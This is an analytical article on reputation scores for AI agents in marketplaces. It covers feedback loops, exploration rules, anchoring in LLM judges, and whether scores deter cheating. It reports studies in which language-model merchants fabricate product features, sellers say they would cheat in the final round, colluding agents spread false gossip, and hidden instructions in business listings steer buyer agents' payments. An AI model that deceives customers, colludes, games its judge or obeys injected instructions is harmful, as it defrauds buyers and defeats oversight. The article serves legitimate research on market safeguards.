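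The ERC-8004 drafts let the agent's owner decide which work to submit and which validator to ask, so the owner can inflate the agent's score. The agent whose work is good 60% of the time scores 0.66 when the weak judge grades every job. If the owner submitted only the good work, the same judge would give it 0.90. The owner could also look for a more lenient judge. Asking several validators, as the June draft allows, would reduce the harm from a single dishonest judge but wouldn't reveal the jobs the owner held back.

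It would be better if the payment system chose jobs for checking at random, or if clients could request a check. The judge also needs a way to settle disputes. A developer in the *ERC-8004* forum describes a validation service that allows at least 24 hours for challenges before it writes a result to the registries. That wait seems sensible for expensive work but would be too long for an agent that needs to hire another within seconds.

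Even random checks can't reveal whether a client is real or invented. An agent's owner could set up fake clients and have them pay for easy tasks that the agent does well. Every payment would be genuine and every verdict correct, but the record would provide little evidence of how the agent handles work that its owner didn't choose.

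## How scores feed on themselves

An owner who invents clients chooses the evidence behind a score. Even when everyone is honest, a score can affect the evidence later used to update it. This feedback loop can make an early mistake last much longer than you would expect from the update rule alone.

An agent's score can affect its later scores in four ways. A high score can bring the agent more tasks, give its answers more weight in a team, or sway the judge that grades it. Owners can also learn from it what the judge rewards.

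### Selection: only the leader gets tested

Suppose agents A and B both pass 80% of tasks and start with a score of 1/2 under the Beta rule. On their first tasks, A passes and rises to 2/3, while B fails and drops to 1/3. If the client now always hires the agent with the higher score, B gets no more work and stays at 1/3 unless A fails its next four tasks or has a similarly bad run later. The probability of this ever happening is about 0.2%.

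The client loses nothing here, because the agents are equally good. But if A passes only 60% of tasks, there is a 12% chance that A passes its first task and B fails. B then has only about a 4% chance of ever getting another task, and the client loses one good result in every five tasks for as long as this lasts. The client can't see the problem from A's record, because A's score settles at an accurate 0.6, which is still higher than B's 1/3.

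Selecting agents by score therefore corrects overestimates but not underestimates. An overrated agent gets work, fails some of it and loses its lead, while an underrated agent gets no chance to prove its score wrong. New agents face the same problem if they start below the leader. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025), a theoretical paper, adds that more tasks bring more recorded reviews and a stronger reputation brings better contracts. Ranking agents by the lower end of their plausible score range strengthens this loop, because the range narrows for agents that get work.

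### What it costs to try other agents

The simplest remedy is to give every agent some trial tasks before choosing one. The table shows how this works for two agents, one that passes 80% of tasks and one that passes 60%. The client has 1,000 tasks in total and gives all the work left after the trial to the agent that passed more trial tasks, or tosses a coin if they tie.

| Trial tasks per agent | Chance of choosing the worse agent | Average number of good results lost |
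|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80 |
| 10 | 16% | 34 |
| 30 | 4% | 14 |

Thirty trials per agent are well worthwhile here, but a market with 500 agents would need 15,000 trial tasks. It makes more sense to keep testing agents while they work, and to give fewer tests to those that are clearly worse.

Upper-confidence-bound selection does this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each agent's average result. *DORA Explorer* (2026) describes the method as trying every option once and then always taking the one with the highest total. A common version is

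average result + √(2 × ln t / n)

where t is the number of tasks so far and n is the number that this agent has done. The bonus shrinks as an agent gets work and slowly grows while it waits. In the example, A has an average of 1 after the first two tasks and B has an average of 0. Even if A passes everything after that, B gets the seventh task.

Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a bonus. The system draws a pass rate from each agent's beta distribution and gives the task to the agent with the higher rate. After A passes one task and B fails one, B has a one-in-six chance of getting the next task. If A reaches eight passes and two failures while B waits, B's chance is still one in 13.

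Qi and colleagues make an agent's chance of getting a task proportional to its reputation, which would give B a third of the work. This prevents lock-in, but it keeps sending work to weaker agents. If two agents had reputations of 0.9 and 0.6, matching their success rates, the weaker one would get 40% of tasks forever, and clients would lose 12 good results per 100 tasks compared with always hiring the stronger one. Under the other two rules, the loss per task shrinks towards zero as evidence accumulates.

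Exploration also conflicts with two precautions from earlier sections. Jamshidi's trust score lowers the ranking of agents with short records, while an upper-confidence bound raises it. Lowering it can be sensible when a large payment is at stake, and raising it can be sensible for a cheap task that someone can check. In an open market, a bonus for newcomers also rewards whitewashing. The formula gives an agent with no past tasks an infinite bonus, so an owner could repeatedly reach the front of the queue by registering new names. A market could reserve a small share of low-value tasks for newcomers and limit the number of trials per owner.

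A client who hires an unknown agent takes the risk, but later clients get most of the benefit. Clients left to themselves will therefore try too few unknown agents, so the market's operator may have to subsidise trial tasks.

### How language models choose partners

Ordinary code can apply these rules, but agents often choose their own partners by reading a history of results. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they choose. A language model repeatedly gave arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had used each peer and how often that peer had been right.

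Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each made 50 choices in each of 30 runs. In many runs they settled on one peer, sometimes the worse one, within the first few rounds and used it almost exclusively. An upper-confidence-bound rule mostly chose the better peer but kept checking the other.

The gap between the peers was small, so some mistakes were inevitable. Even a client who gave each peer 25 questions would find the worse one ahead about a fifth of the time. Always choosing the worse peer would also give only about five fewer correct answers in 50 questions. But the models stopped comparing the peers early, which is worrying because the same habit would lose more correct answers with a larger gap or a longer run.

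In another experiment, four different models could consult one another on hard science questions. GPT-5 chose Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. The other two peers were also small models, so the preference may have done little harm, but so few interactions with them could hardly have shown whether they were better.

Choi and colleagues also gave ten agents different documents and asked questions that only some of the documents could answer. Agents told to balance exploration and exploitation did worse than agents that picked partners at random. The useful partner changed from question to question, so sticking with a favourite worked poorly. A selection algorithm that also factored in how much the agents' answers differed did better than both.

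Choi and colleagues prove that, in one constructed case, always choosing the peer with the best average leads to a loss that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Under simplifying assumptions, their algorithm's expected loss over T tasks grows no faster than √T × log T, so its expected loss per task tends to zero.

Explaining the rule to the model may not be enough. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) gives an example in which Gemma 2 27B wrote down the upper-confidence-bound rule and calculated the values roughly correctly, but still picked the option with the best results so far. It seems safer to let code make the choice.

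### Small leads and early popularity

The loop is stronger when buyers react more to small differences in ratings. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 17 language models chose between pairs of similar products in a simulated online shop. The ratings in each pair differed by at most ten percentage points. For 14 of the 17 models, the higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 34 to 81 percentage points. Among 30 human participants who saw the same pairs, the effect was 5 points and not statistically significant.

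A one-point lead in ratings rarely had a much greater effect than a small one, so many of these buyers came close to always choosing the product with the higher rating. If they chose agents in the same way, one lucky verdict could redirect most of the work. Ratings had less influence, and price had more, when the prompt described a user who cared little about other customers' opinions.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that three AI shopping agents preferred products with more reviews as well as those with higher ratings. The preference for more reviews creates a more direct loop, because each sale can add a review whether or not the product is good.

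The best evidence that early popularity can feed on itself comes from research on people. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads.

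Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and a song's success varied more from one world to another. Both effects grew when the site sorted the songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers showed some of the 12,207 participants reversed popularity figures for the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

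These findings apply more closely to review counts, total earnings or credit that accumulates with every success than to pass rates. A download count rises every time someone chooses the song, while a pass rate rises only if the agent does good work. Judging a program also differs from choosing a song by taste, because a client can often check the program's quality.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* argues that a better option can still overtake a popular one if enough people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, because their choices give others a reason to switch. This correction may work less well with AI buyers if most of them run on a few models that react to ratings in the same way.

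### Influence: heavier votes bring larger gains and losses

If a team weights answers by score, an agent with a high score has more effect on the result and so gets more of the credit or blame. The rule from the team experiment multiplies each score by 1 + 0.1 × contribution × reward. Suppose agents X and Y have scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge sets their contributions in proportion to their scores. A success raises X's score by 6% and Y's by 4%, while a failure lowers them by the same percentages. The gap between them therefore grows after a success and shrinks after a failure, whichever agent was right.

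In a team that usually succeeds, an early lead grows by itself. Without a cap on the scores, 22 successes in a row would raise X's share of the total weight from 60% to 75%, even if Y was just as good.

The way the judge divides the credit determines whether the loop corrects an undeserved lead. Suppose agent X is right 60% of the time and agent Y 90%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the team follows X because X has the higher score. If the judge always divides the credit by weight, X's score goes from 1.5 times Y's to about 2.3 times after 100 tasks, so the team never follows Y over X, even though Y is right more often.

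A more careful judge would check whose answer the team used, and give X all the credit or blame when X and Y disagree. X's influence would then speed up the correction, because X would take the full loss whenever it overruled a correct answer from Y. Y would catch up after about 15 tasks.

If X were right only 40% of the time, even the judge that divides credit by weight would shrink X's lead. But it would never put Y ahead, because agents with equal scores would always gain and lose equally. The simplest way to break the loop is to grade each agent's own answer before the team merges them, so that an agent's weight can't affect how it is graded.

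Peer ratings create a similar loop. In the system that Lou and colleagues built, agents with high reputations have more influence over other agents' reputations, so two well-regarded agents that overrate each other would help keep each other influential.

The case for the influence loop depends on these calculations. The experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues include the loop, but comparing teams with and without scores can't separate the loop's effect from the other benefits and drawbacks of weighting.

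### Anchoring: the old score enters the verdict

A judge that sees an agent's score may partly repeat it. Suppose a verdict is an equal mix of the evidence and the old score. Under a moving average, the update becomes

new score = (1 − w) × old score + w × (½ × evidence + ½ × old score)

which simplifies to

new score = (1 − w/2) × old score + (w/2) × evidence

The judge has halved the weight of new evidence. At w = 0.1, the half-life of an undeserved score rises from about 6.6 tasks to 13.5. The long-run average doesn't change, and the score fluctuates less. Setting w = 0.05 without anchoring would have the same effect, so with this rule anchoring mainly makes the score change more slowly than the designer intended.

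Anchoring does more harm under the Beta rule, which already gives each new verdict less weight than the last. If the score is wrong after the first task, 3% of the error remains after 97 more tasks without anchoring, compared with 18% with an equal mix.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, a middling agent's score can settle near 1 or near 0, depending on early luck. Suppose the judge's ratings of the agent's work alone average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the judge passes a task if the average of its rating and the agent's current score is at least 0.5. At a score of 0.5, the agent passes half its tasks. If a few lucky results raise the score to 0.6, it passes 75%, which pushes the score higher, and at 0.7 it passes 91%. A few unlucky results have the opposite effect. Either way, the final score will look well supported by a long record.

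*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured how much earlier grades affect a judge. Eight language models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some prompts, the researchers described the text as a revision and included a made-up earlier score below 4, the mark needed for acceptance. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average when the prompt included this score. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed its grades, and the average effect on code reviews was small.

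On one summary, each extra point in the made-up earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new grade by about 0.27 points, which would lengthen the half-life in the example to 9.1 tasks. With instructions to reason step by step, the increase was 0.51 points, close to the equal mix assumed above. But on a piece of creative writing, showing an earlier score lowered the grade, and the size of that score made almost no difference, so the judges were not simply averaging the evidence with the old score.

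A test on real data showed that the effect can preserve mistakes. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 marketing messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of the labels when it couldn't see them, but only 11.3% when it could. On another set of messages, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label made it switch to that label in 17 of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without one.

These experiments only approximate the problem of reputation, because the judges saw an earlier grade for the same piece of work, not a score for its author. The made-up grades were also all below the acceptance mark, so the results can't show whether a high score would raise the next one.

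### Status, and hiding it from the judge

Studies of academic review come closer to testing an author's reputation. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini review ten scientific papers with invented authors at four real universities. Identical papers got lower quality marks in every field when the author came from a less prestigious university. The effect on rejection decisions was smaller and less certain.

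People do this too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for those at top institutions. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) links such results to the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for how famous scientists tend to get more than their share of credit.

The obvious remedy is to leave the agent's name and score out of the judge's prompt, which is more reliable than telling the judge to ignore them. In the message test, a warning prevented the drop in accuracy that wrong labels otherwise caused. In the summary test, a warning stopped the size of the earlier score from affecting the grades, but GPT-4.1's grades were still 0.46 points lower than when it saw no earlier score. Step-by-step reasoning made that drop larger. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that leaving out irrelevant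 information is the direct safeguard.

Hiding an agent's score may not conceal its identity. In the peer-review study, GPT-4o-mini could name who really wrote six of the ten papers, probably because its training data included earlier versions or press coverage. Howell and colleagues had to change the titles and abstracts to prevent this. A judge might likewise recognise an agent from its style, and an agent could mention its excellent rating in its work. An operator can test for both problems by having the judge grade the same work with high, low and no scores attached, and again after another model has rewritten it.

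A system can hide the score from the judge and still use it. Code can combine the score with the verdict when a client decides whether to accept the work. The update rule should receive only the verdict, so that the old score isn't counted as new evidence.

### Adaptation: learning what the judge rewards

Owners can see which versions of their agents score well, keep those and drop the rest, even if they don't understand the judge. If the judge rewards something other than good work, this process will select for it.

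With the judge that passes 90% of good work and 30% of bad work, an agent whose work is good 60% of the time scores 0.66. If its owner raises that share to 65%, the score rises to 0.69. If the owner instead makes bad work look more convincing, so that the judge passes 40% of it, the score rises to 0.70. The second change raises the score more without improving the work, and it probably costs the owner less.

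Polish helps an agent more when it has more bad work to disguise. For an agent whose work is good 95% of the time, the same polish would add only 0.005 to its score, while five more percentage points of good work would still add 0.03. The owners of the weakest agents therefore have the most to gain from exploiting the judge's mistakes.

Competition can then spread those mistakes through a market. In an earlier example, a lenient judge gave 0.81 to an agent whose work was good 60% of the time and 0.75 to one whose work was good 75% of the time. Suppose the worse type starts with 10% of the market, and each type grows in proportion to its score. After 29 rounds, the worse type has half the market. The average score rises from 0.76 to 0.78 over those rounds, while the share of good work falls from 73.5% to 67.5%.

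Some apparent gains come from luck and fade. If an owner tries 20 equally good versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best results, that version's score will probably fall on later tasks. But a gain from a judge's consistent bias lasts, because the same judge grades the later tasks too.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which some AI agents bought meals or building work for customers and others represented businesses. Buyers chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. A seller that learned from its sales would find that answering faster increased them more than improving its service did.

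Bansal and colleagues may go too far in describing this as an advantage of speed over quality. Their test of whether buyers favoured the first search result used three identical businesses. If the offers were also equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. Other results do suggest that buyers search too little. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found, and their customers generally did worse when the search returned more options.

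The researchers also added false claims to some business descriptions, such as invented awards or 50,000 satisfied customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune, while GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent more money to those businesses. Hidden instructions to the buyer were even more effective, and the vulnerable models often sent all their payments to the businesses that used such instructions.

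There is less evidence for adaptation. In the simulated market, the researchers wrote the false claims, and neither buyers nor sellers learned from earlier sales. The results show which tricks would pay, but not how quickly sellers would discover them or how buyers would respond. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes work showing that carefully written web pages can make AI search assistants recommend one seller and discredit its competitors, but that as more sellers do this, the assistants recommend all the products less often. Each seller has a reason to join in, although they would all do better if none did. To test adaptation to reputation scores, an experiment would have to let owners revise their agents over many rounds in response to a judge's scores, while people graded the same work.

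An operator can run a small version of that check continuously by having people grade a random sample of work each month. If the judge's scores rise faster than the human scores, the agents are probably adapting to the judge. Replacing the judge removes the bias they have learned to exploit, but only until their owners learn the new judge's bias.

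## Whether scores make agents behave better

A score can steer work to better agents, but it deters misconduct only if the agent, or the owner who writes its instructions, expects cheating to be unprofitable. For that, the agent must know about the score, its future earnings must depend on the score, misconduct must have a high enough chance of lowering the score, and the agent must expect to keep working long enough for the loss to matter.

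### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose cheating on one task brings an extra gain of G, and the system notices with probability d. A caught agent earns L less on every later task. After each task, the agent gets another one with probability δ, so it can expect δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) more tasks. A self-interested agent stays honest if the expected future loss exceeds the immediate gain:

d × L × δ/(1 − δ) > G

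Suppose an agent earns $10 per task with a good score and $4 with a bad one, and could gain $20 by cheating now. The judge catches 70% of bad work. If the chance of another task is always 90%, the agent expects nine more, and cheating loses it an average of 0.7 × $6 × 9 = $37.80 in future earnings, which is more than the $20 gain. If the chance is 80%, the agent expects only four more tasks and the average loss falls to $16.80, so cheating is profitable. An agent that doesn't know about the score will act as if this loss were zero.

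The example assumes that a bad score lasts forever. If the score recovers after three tasks, the expected loss at 90% drops to about $10, which is too small to deter the agent. Discounting old results keeps a score accurate when an agent changes, but it also weakens the deterrent.

False failures also weaken the incentive not to cheat. Suppose the judge also fails 10% of honest work, and an agent permanently loses its good score after any failure. Even an honest agent will then probably lose its score before long, so the score is worth less to it, and behaving well this time doesn't guarantee that it keeps the score. The expected loss from cheating falls from $37.80 to about $17, which is less than the $20 gain from cheating.

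### The last round

If everyone knows which round is the last, an agent that cheats in it has no later tasks to lose, however good the judge is, so any gain makes cheating worthwhile. If clients expect every agent to cheat in that round whatever its record, a good record has no value there, and no agent has a reason to protect its record in the round before. The same argument applies to each earlier round in turn.

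Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove this for a donation game. In each round, agents meet in random pairs, and one of them can give up an amount c so that the other gains a larger amount b. The same two agents never meet again, so only other agents can reward a donor's generosity. Self-interested agents never give anything if they know which round is the last.

Without a known end, giving can pay. Agents take turns as donor and recipient, so a donor in a generous group can expect

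−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

where γ is how much the agent values the next round relative to this one. If the others refuse to help anyone with a record of refusing, a donor that refuses gets nothing from then on. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing when γ ≥ c/b. For a gift that costs $1 and is worth $5, γ only has to be 0.2. But a group in which nobody ever gives is stable too, since a good reputation has no value if nobody acts on it.

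Human sellers are less ruthless than the theory predicts, but their behavior does change before they leave a market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that eBay sellers received 44% more negative feedback before they left the site. An owner who plans to retire an agent likewise knows when its last round will be, even if its clients don't.

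### Merchants that invent product features

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built a simulated shop from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands and had language models write the listings as merchants. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features and its competitors' listings. Any feature it added that the product's full record didn't support counted as a fabrication.

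Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features that the merchants added were false, although the prompt told them to list only features the product had. The pressure also came from the prompt, since one version made beating competitors the merchant's only objective and another told it to ignore generic disclaimers. The figures therefore partly measure which of two conflicting instructions a model follows.

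Only one of six ways to phrase the request for honesty made much difference. It warned that false claims would lead to complaints and a lower reputation. In one test, this warning reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 81% and 72%.

A platform usually can't check whether a jacket is waterproof. It sees complaints, which miss some deceived customers and include some mistaken ones. CARP, the penalty that Yang and colleagues designed for this situation, uses only the complaint rate D and the seller's current reputation r, which lies between 0 and 1:

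penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 0.075 in the experiments, is roughly the rate of mistaken complaints an honest seller gets, and only complaints above that rate count. If 5% of customers complain wrongly, the seller loses nothing, and if 20% complain, only 0.125 counts against it. This deals with the false failures in the earlier example. In the simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under the Beta rule and 89% under CARP without the threshold.

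The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers because customers are assumed to examine their claims less closely, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. With λ = 3.6, the penalty for each complaint above the threshold is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for a seller with a reputation of zero.

This only partly makes up for the weaker scrutiny, because the rule subtracts the threshold before multiplying by the factor. Suppose two sellers each mislead half their customers. Of those misled, 92% complain about the untrusted seller and 20% about the fully trusted one, which makes the factor 4.6. For both sellers, 5% of the satisfied customers also complain by mistake. The complaint rates are then 0.485 and 0.125, and subtracting the threshold of 0.075 leaves 0.41 and 0.05. The factor raises the trusted seller's penalty from 0.05c to 0.23c, which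 is still well below the untrusted seller's 0.41c.

Yang and colleagues derived the value of 3.6, rather than measuring it, from assumptions about how much more customers believe a trusted seller and how much this belief suppresses complaints. A platform can't estimate either from complaints alone, because it never learns which customers were misled. They also assumed the rates of true and mistaken complaints, and the proposed way of estimating τ works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

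### Why the penalty alone changed nothing

The researchers paired CARP with SPARC, a short note that code adds to a merchant's prompt only after the merchant's reputation falls. The note attributes the fall to whatever the merchant changed in its last listing and includes an instruction to reverse that change. In a version with memory, a similar reminder then stays in the prompt for the rest of the run. Some merchants instead got a placebo note of similar length at the same moments, with an instruction to review the wording and organisation of their listings.

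| Group | Can reputation fall? | Added note | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (free lying) | no | none | starting point |
| B | no | placebo | within 4 points of A |
| C | yes | placebo | about the same as B |
| D | yes | SPARC with memory | 17 to 62 points below B |

The two open models, Gemma and Llama, fabricated the most and improved the most, by 57 and 62 points, ending at 16% and 20%. The other two models improved by 17 and 34 points. Without memory, merchants went back to fabricating each time their reputation recovered.

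The results for group C cast doubt on Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the merchants were acting from self-interest. That conclusion rests on the merchants lying when there was no penalty and holding back when lying lost them sales, but group C merchants also lost reputation and sales when they lied, and they went on lying. Merchants improved only when they received a note with the cause of the loss and instructions on what to do. The placebo rules out the possibility that any interruption would have worked, but no group received SPARC's note without a penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from obedience to the note.

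The merchants' explanations don't settle this. A language model classified 62% to 80% of them as self-correction, meaning the merchant blamed a fall in its results on a claim it had added and decided to withdraw the claim. A merchant that only paraphrased the note would nearly meet that definition.

Timing seems to matter. When the prompt explained in every round how false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, fabrication stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% under SPARC. Apparently, an agent can know about a score and still not act on it. SPARC has to run on the merchant's side, and an owner who profits from false claims has little reason to install it.

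CARP can still protect customers from merchants that don't reform, because a lower reputation reduces those merchants' sales. It works less well when agents misjudge their own interests. The researchers told some merchants about the threshold and asked them to lie just enough to stay below it. If the merchants had calculated this perfectly, the harm rate would have been about 2%. Instead, they exceeded the threshold and lost their reputations, and the harm rate was still 24% to 35%.

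### Sellers whose ratings cost them nothing

By contrast, sellers in TruthMarketTwin, a simulation built by Lei and colleagues, could have cheated freely but mostly didn't. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller earned $6 by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then rated the seller.

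In every round, the researchers also asked each seller what it would do in five situations. The sellers kept no memory of these questions.

| Situation | Share choosing the exploitative answer |
|---|---|
| This is the final round | 100% |
| Your record is bad and you can start again under a new identity | 63.4% |
| The market has just opened and buyers know nothing about you | 43.4% |
| You could cut prices to build a high reputation quickly | 23.2% |
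| Ratings appear only after a delay | 16.2% |

The 23.2% is meant to represent sellers that would exploit unequal transaction values by earning a reputation on cheap sales and abusing it on expensive ones. But the question was about cutting prices, which sellers in this market couldn't do, and exploiting the reputation later was only implied. The delayed-ratings question was more directly about whether the seller planned to be dishonest until its ratings reflected it.

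The sellers cheated less than their statements suggested. With ratings as the only safeguard, 13% of sales were deceptive (an average of 45.8 out of 357 per run). The results published alongside the questions put the share of deceptive listings at 26%, so it varied a good deal. The product counts also show no sign of the sellers' unanimous plan to cheat in the final round. If all ten had spent their whole budgets on low-quality products, they could have made 90 in that round. After the first round, the market averaged only 10 to 13 low-quality products per round, including those that sellers labelled honestly.

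Ratings can't explain this restraint, because they had no effect on earnings. Prices were fixed, and the buyers could and did buy everything on offer, so L in the inequality above was zero. A seller that cheated with its whole budget would have made $54 per round, compared with $16 for an honest seller that made only high-quality goods. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that any deception rate below 100% therefore reflects the models' behaviour and not the incentives. The prompt said that a higher rating might attract more buyers, and the sellers apparently never discovered that it didn't. The experiment can't show how well ratings deter cheating when ratings affect sales.

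In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a product by staking $8 on the claim that it was high quality. A deceived buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the stake. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, the seller expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars from it, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when p exceeds 1/4.

Deceptive sales fell to 14.0 per run, or 3% of the total. Sellers' combined profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' combined benefit nearly doubled. Incentives can't fully explain the change, because warrants were optional and buyers bought everything with or without one. A seller who cared only about profit would have kept cheating without a warrant.

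Further runs show how sensitive these sellers were to text. The researchers opened a channel between the sellers and posted a message about higher platform fees, a price war or urgent debts. They expected the pressure to encourage fraud, but with ratings alone there were only 7 to 10 deceptive sales per run, compared with 45.8 in the main comparison. Adding warrants cut them to zero after the fees message and to one after the debts message. After the price war message, there were 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without, which is no real difference across five runs.

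### Reputations written in words

An agent's reputation can also consist of what other agents write about it. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents form opinions from direct encounters and from gossip. After an encounter, each agent writes a short description of its partner's reputation and of its own, and adds a number from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to stay in contact with the partner and whether to gossip about it to a third agent.

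Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini played three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. In the energy game, agents choose whether to join a scheme that saves electricity for everyone but makes those who join somewhat less comfortable. In the investment game, one agent entrusts money to another, which can share the proceeds as agreed or keep more for itself. The table shows the average rate of cooperation near the end of five runs.

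| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, RepuNet also raised cooperation for two other models, from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half the agents had instructions to be self-interested and half to be altruistic, so agents that followed their instructions would have cooperated about half the time. Without RepuNet, most of the altruists must have stopped cooperating.

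With RepuNet, many self-interested agents must have started cooperating. In the energy game, where each agent decides for itself, a participation rate of 85% means that at least 70% of the self-interested agents took part. The results of the other two games are harder to interpret because agents could choose their partners. Cooperation may have increased partly because cooperative agents found one another and avoided the rest.

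RepuNet also repeatedly prompts its agents to consider how others see them, and agents in the control group got no comparable prompts. The experiment therefore can't separate the fear of losing partners from the effect of being reminded about reputation. A placebo like the one Yang and colleagues used would have helped separate the two.

Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only two to four points, about as much as the results varied between runs. Agents could already judge partners from experience. About 90% of the gossip in the energy game was positive, so it could have done little to warn them about freeloaders.

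Gossip matters more when agents never meet the same partner twice. Zhu and colleagues tested this in their donation game with a system called ALIGN. After each round, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and later donors can read all the messages. In the control group, the same agents played without messages. The table shows how often donors gave when they were told in the prompt that the game would continue indefinitely.

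| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

All eight models gave more with gossip, although each result comes from five runs and the standard errors for Gemini and Qwen3 exceed 20 points. The researchers classify the last four models in the table as reasoning models. When the prompt announced a fixed number of rounds, these models mostly refused to give even with gossip, as the last-round argument predicts, though some of the chat models kept giving. The reasoning models also gave more when the prompt told them to value the future more highly.

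The published scores imply that each of these agents acted as donor only four times, so the agents were responding to a description of a long game rather than to experience of playing one.

In the theory, recipients have no reason to tell the truth, because their messages don't affect their own payoffs. Colluders have a reason to lie. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that never gave, praised each other and falsely criticised the honest agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more on average than the colluders, partly because they checked the messages against their own experience. This is encouraging, but two liars are a milder threat than the groups of fake reviewers in the blockchain registries. The honest agents may also have lost some earnings to the colluders, even when they earned more than them.

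The wording of the messages helped. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1, the agents gave much less unless the prompt explained that 1 was good, and several models did worse even with the explanation. A bare number may therefore deter less than a sentence of criticism, at least when nobody tells the agents what the number means.

### Incentives, instructions or human habits?

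The best evidence that incentives work comes from the reasoning models in the donation game. They gave when a reputation could earn them more and refused when it couldn't, whereas an agent that was simply being nice would have given either way. But the prompt told them to be self-interested, rational and far-sighted, and to ask whether a different choice would increase their total payoff. Donation games are also a standard topic in research, so the models may have recognised the textbook answer. The results show that these models can work out when a reputation is worth protecting when told to maximise their earnings, but not that an agent with ordinary business instructions would do the same.

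The improvement in SPARC looks more like compliance with a prompt, because the merchants improved only when a note specified what to undo. Habits learned from human writing, in which decent people don't usually cheat whenever they can, better explain why the chat models kept giving during games with a known end, and why the GPT-4o sellers mostly stayed honest when cheating would have more than tripled their income. All three explanations could apply to RepuNet, but its design can't separate them.

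In both simulated markets, the agents learned little from their own results. Yang and colleagues' merchants kept lying even though it lost them sales. Lei and colleagues' sellers could have lied without losing anything, but they stayed mostly honest. The prompt's wording influenced the agents more than profits did. To deter such agents, a platform would have to tell them clearly what they stand to lose, but an agent's owner controls its prompt and can leave that out.

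A score may deter the agent's owner, who collects the fees and can rewrite the agent, more than the agent itself, but none of the four studies includes owners who revise their agents. A good test would use identical prompts in two markets, let ratings affect sales in only one, and run both long enough for owners or agents to notice the difference.

### Deposits and checks

A deposit still works in the last round because it doesn't depend on future rounds. It also helps when deterrence fails. In the market with warrants, a buyer who received a low-quality product at the high-quality price lost $4, but one who successfully challenged a warrant came out $3 ahead after paying the fee. The buyer got the money whether or not the seller understood the incentive. Checking the work before payment also helps when deterrence fails, because it stops bad work whatever the agent intended.

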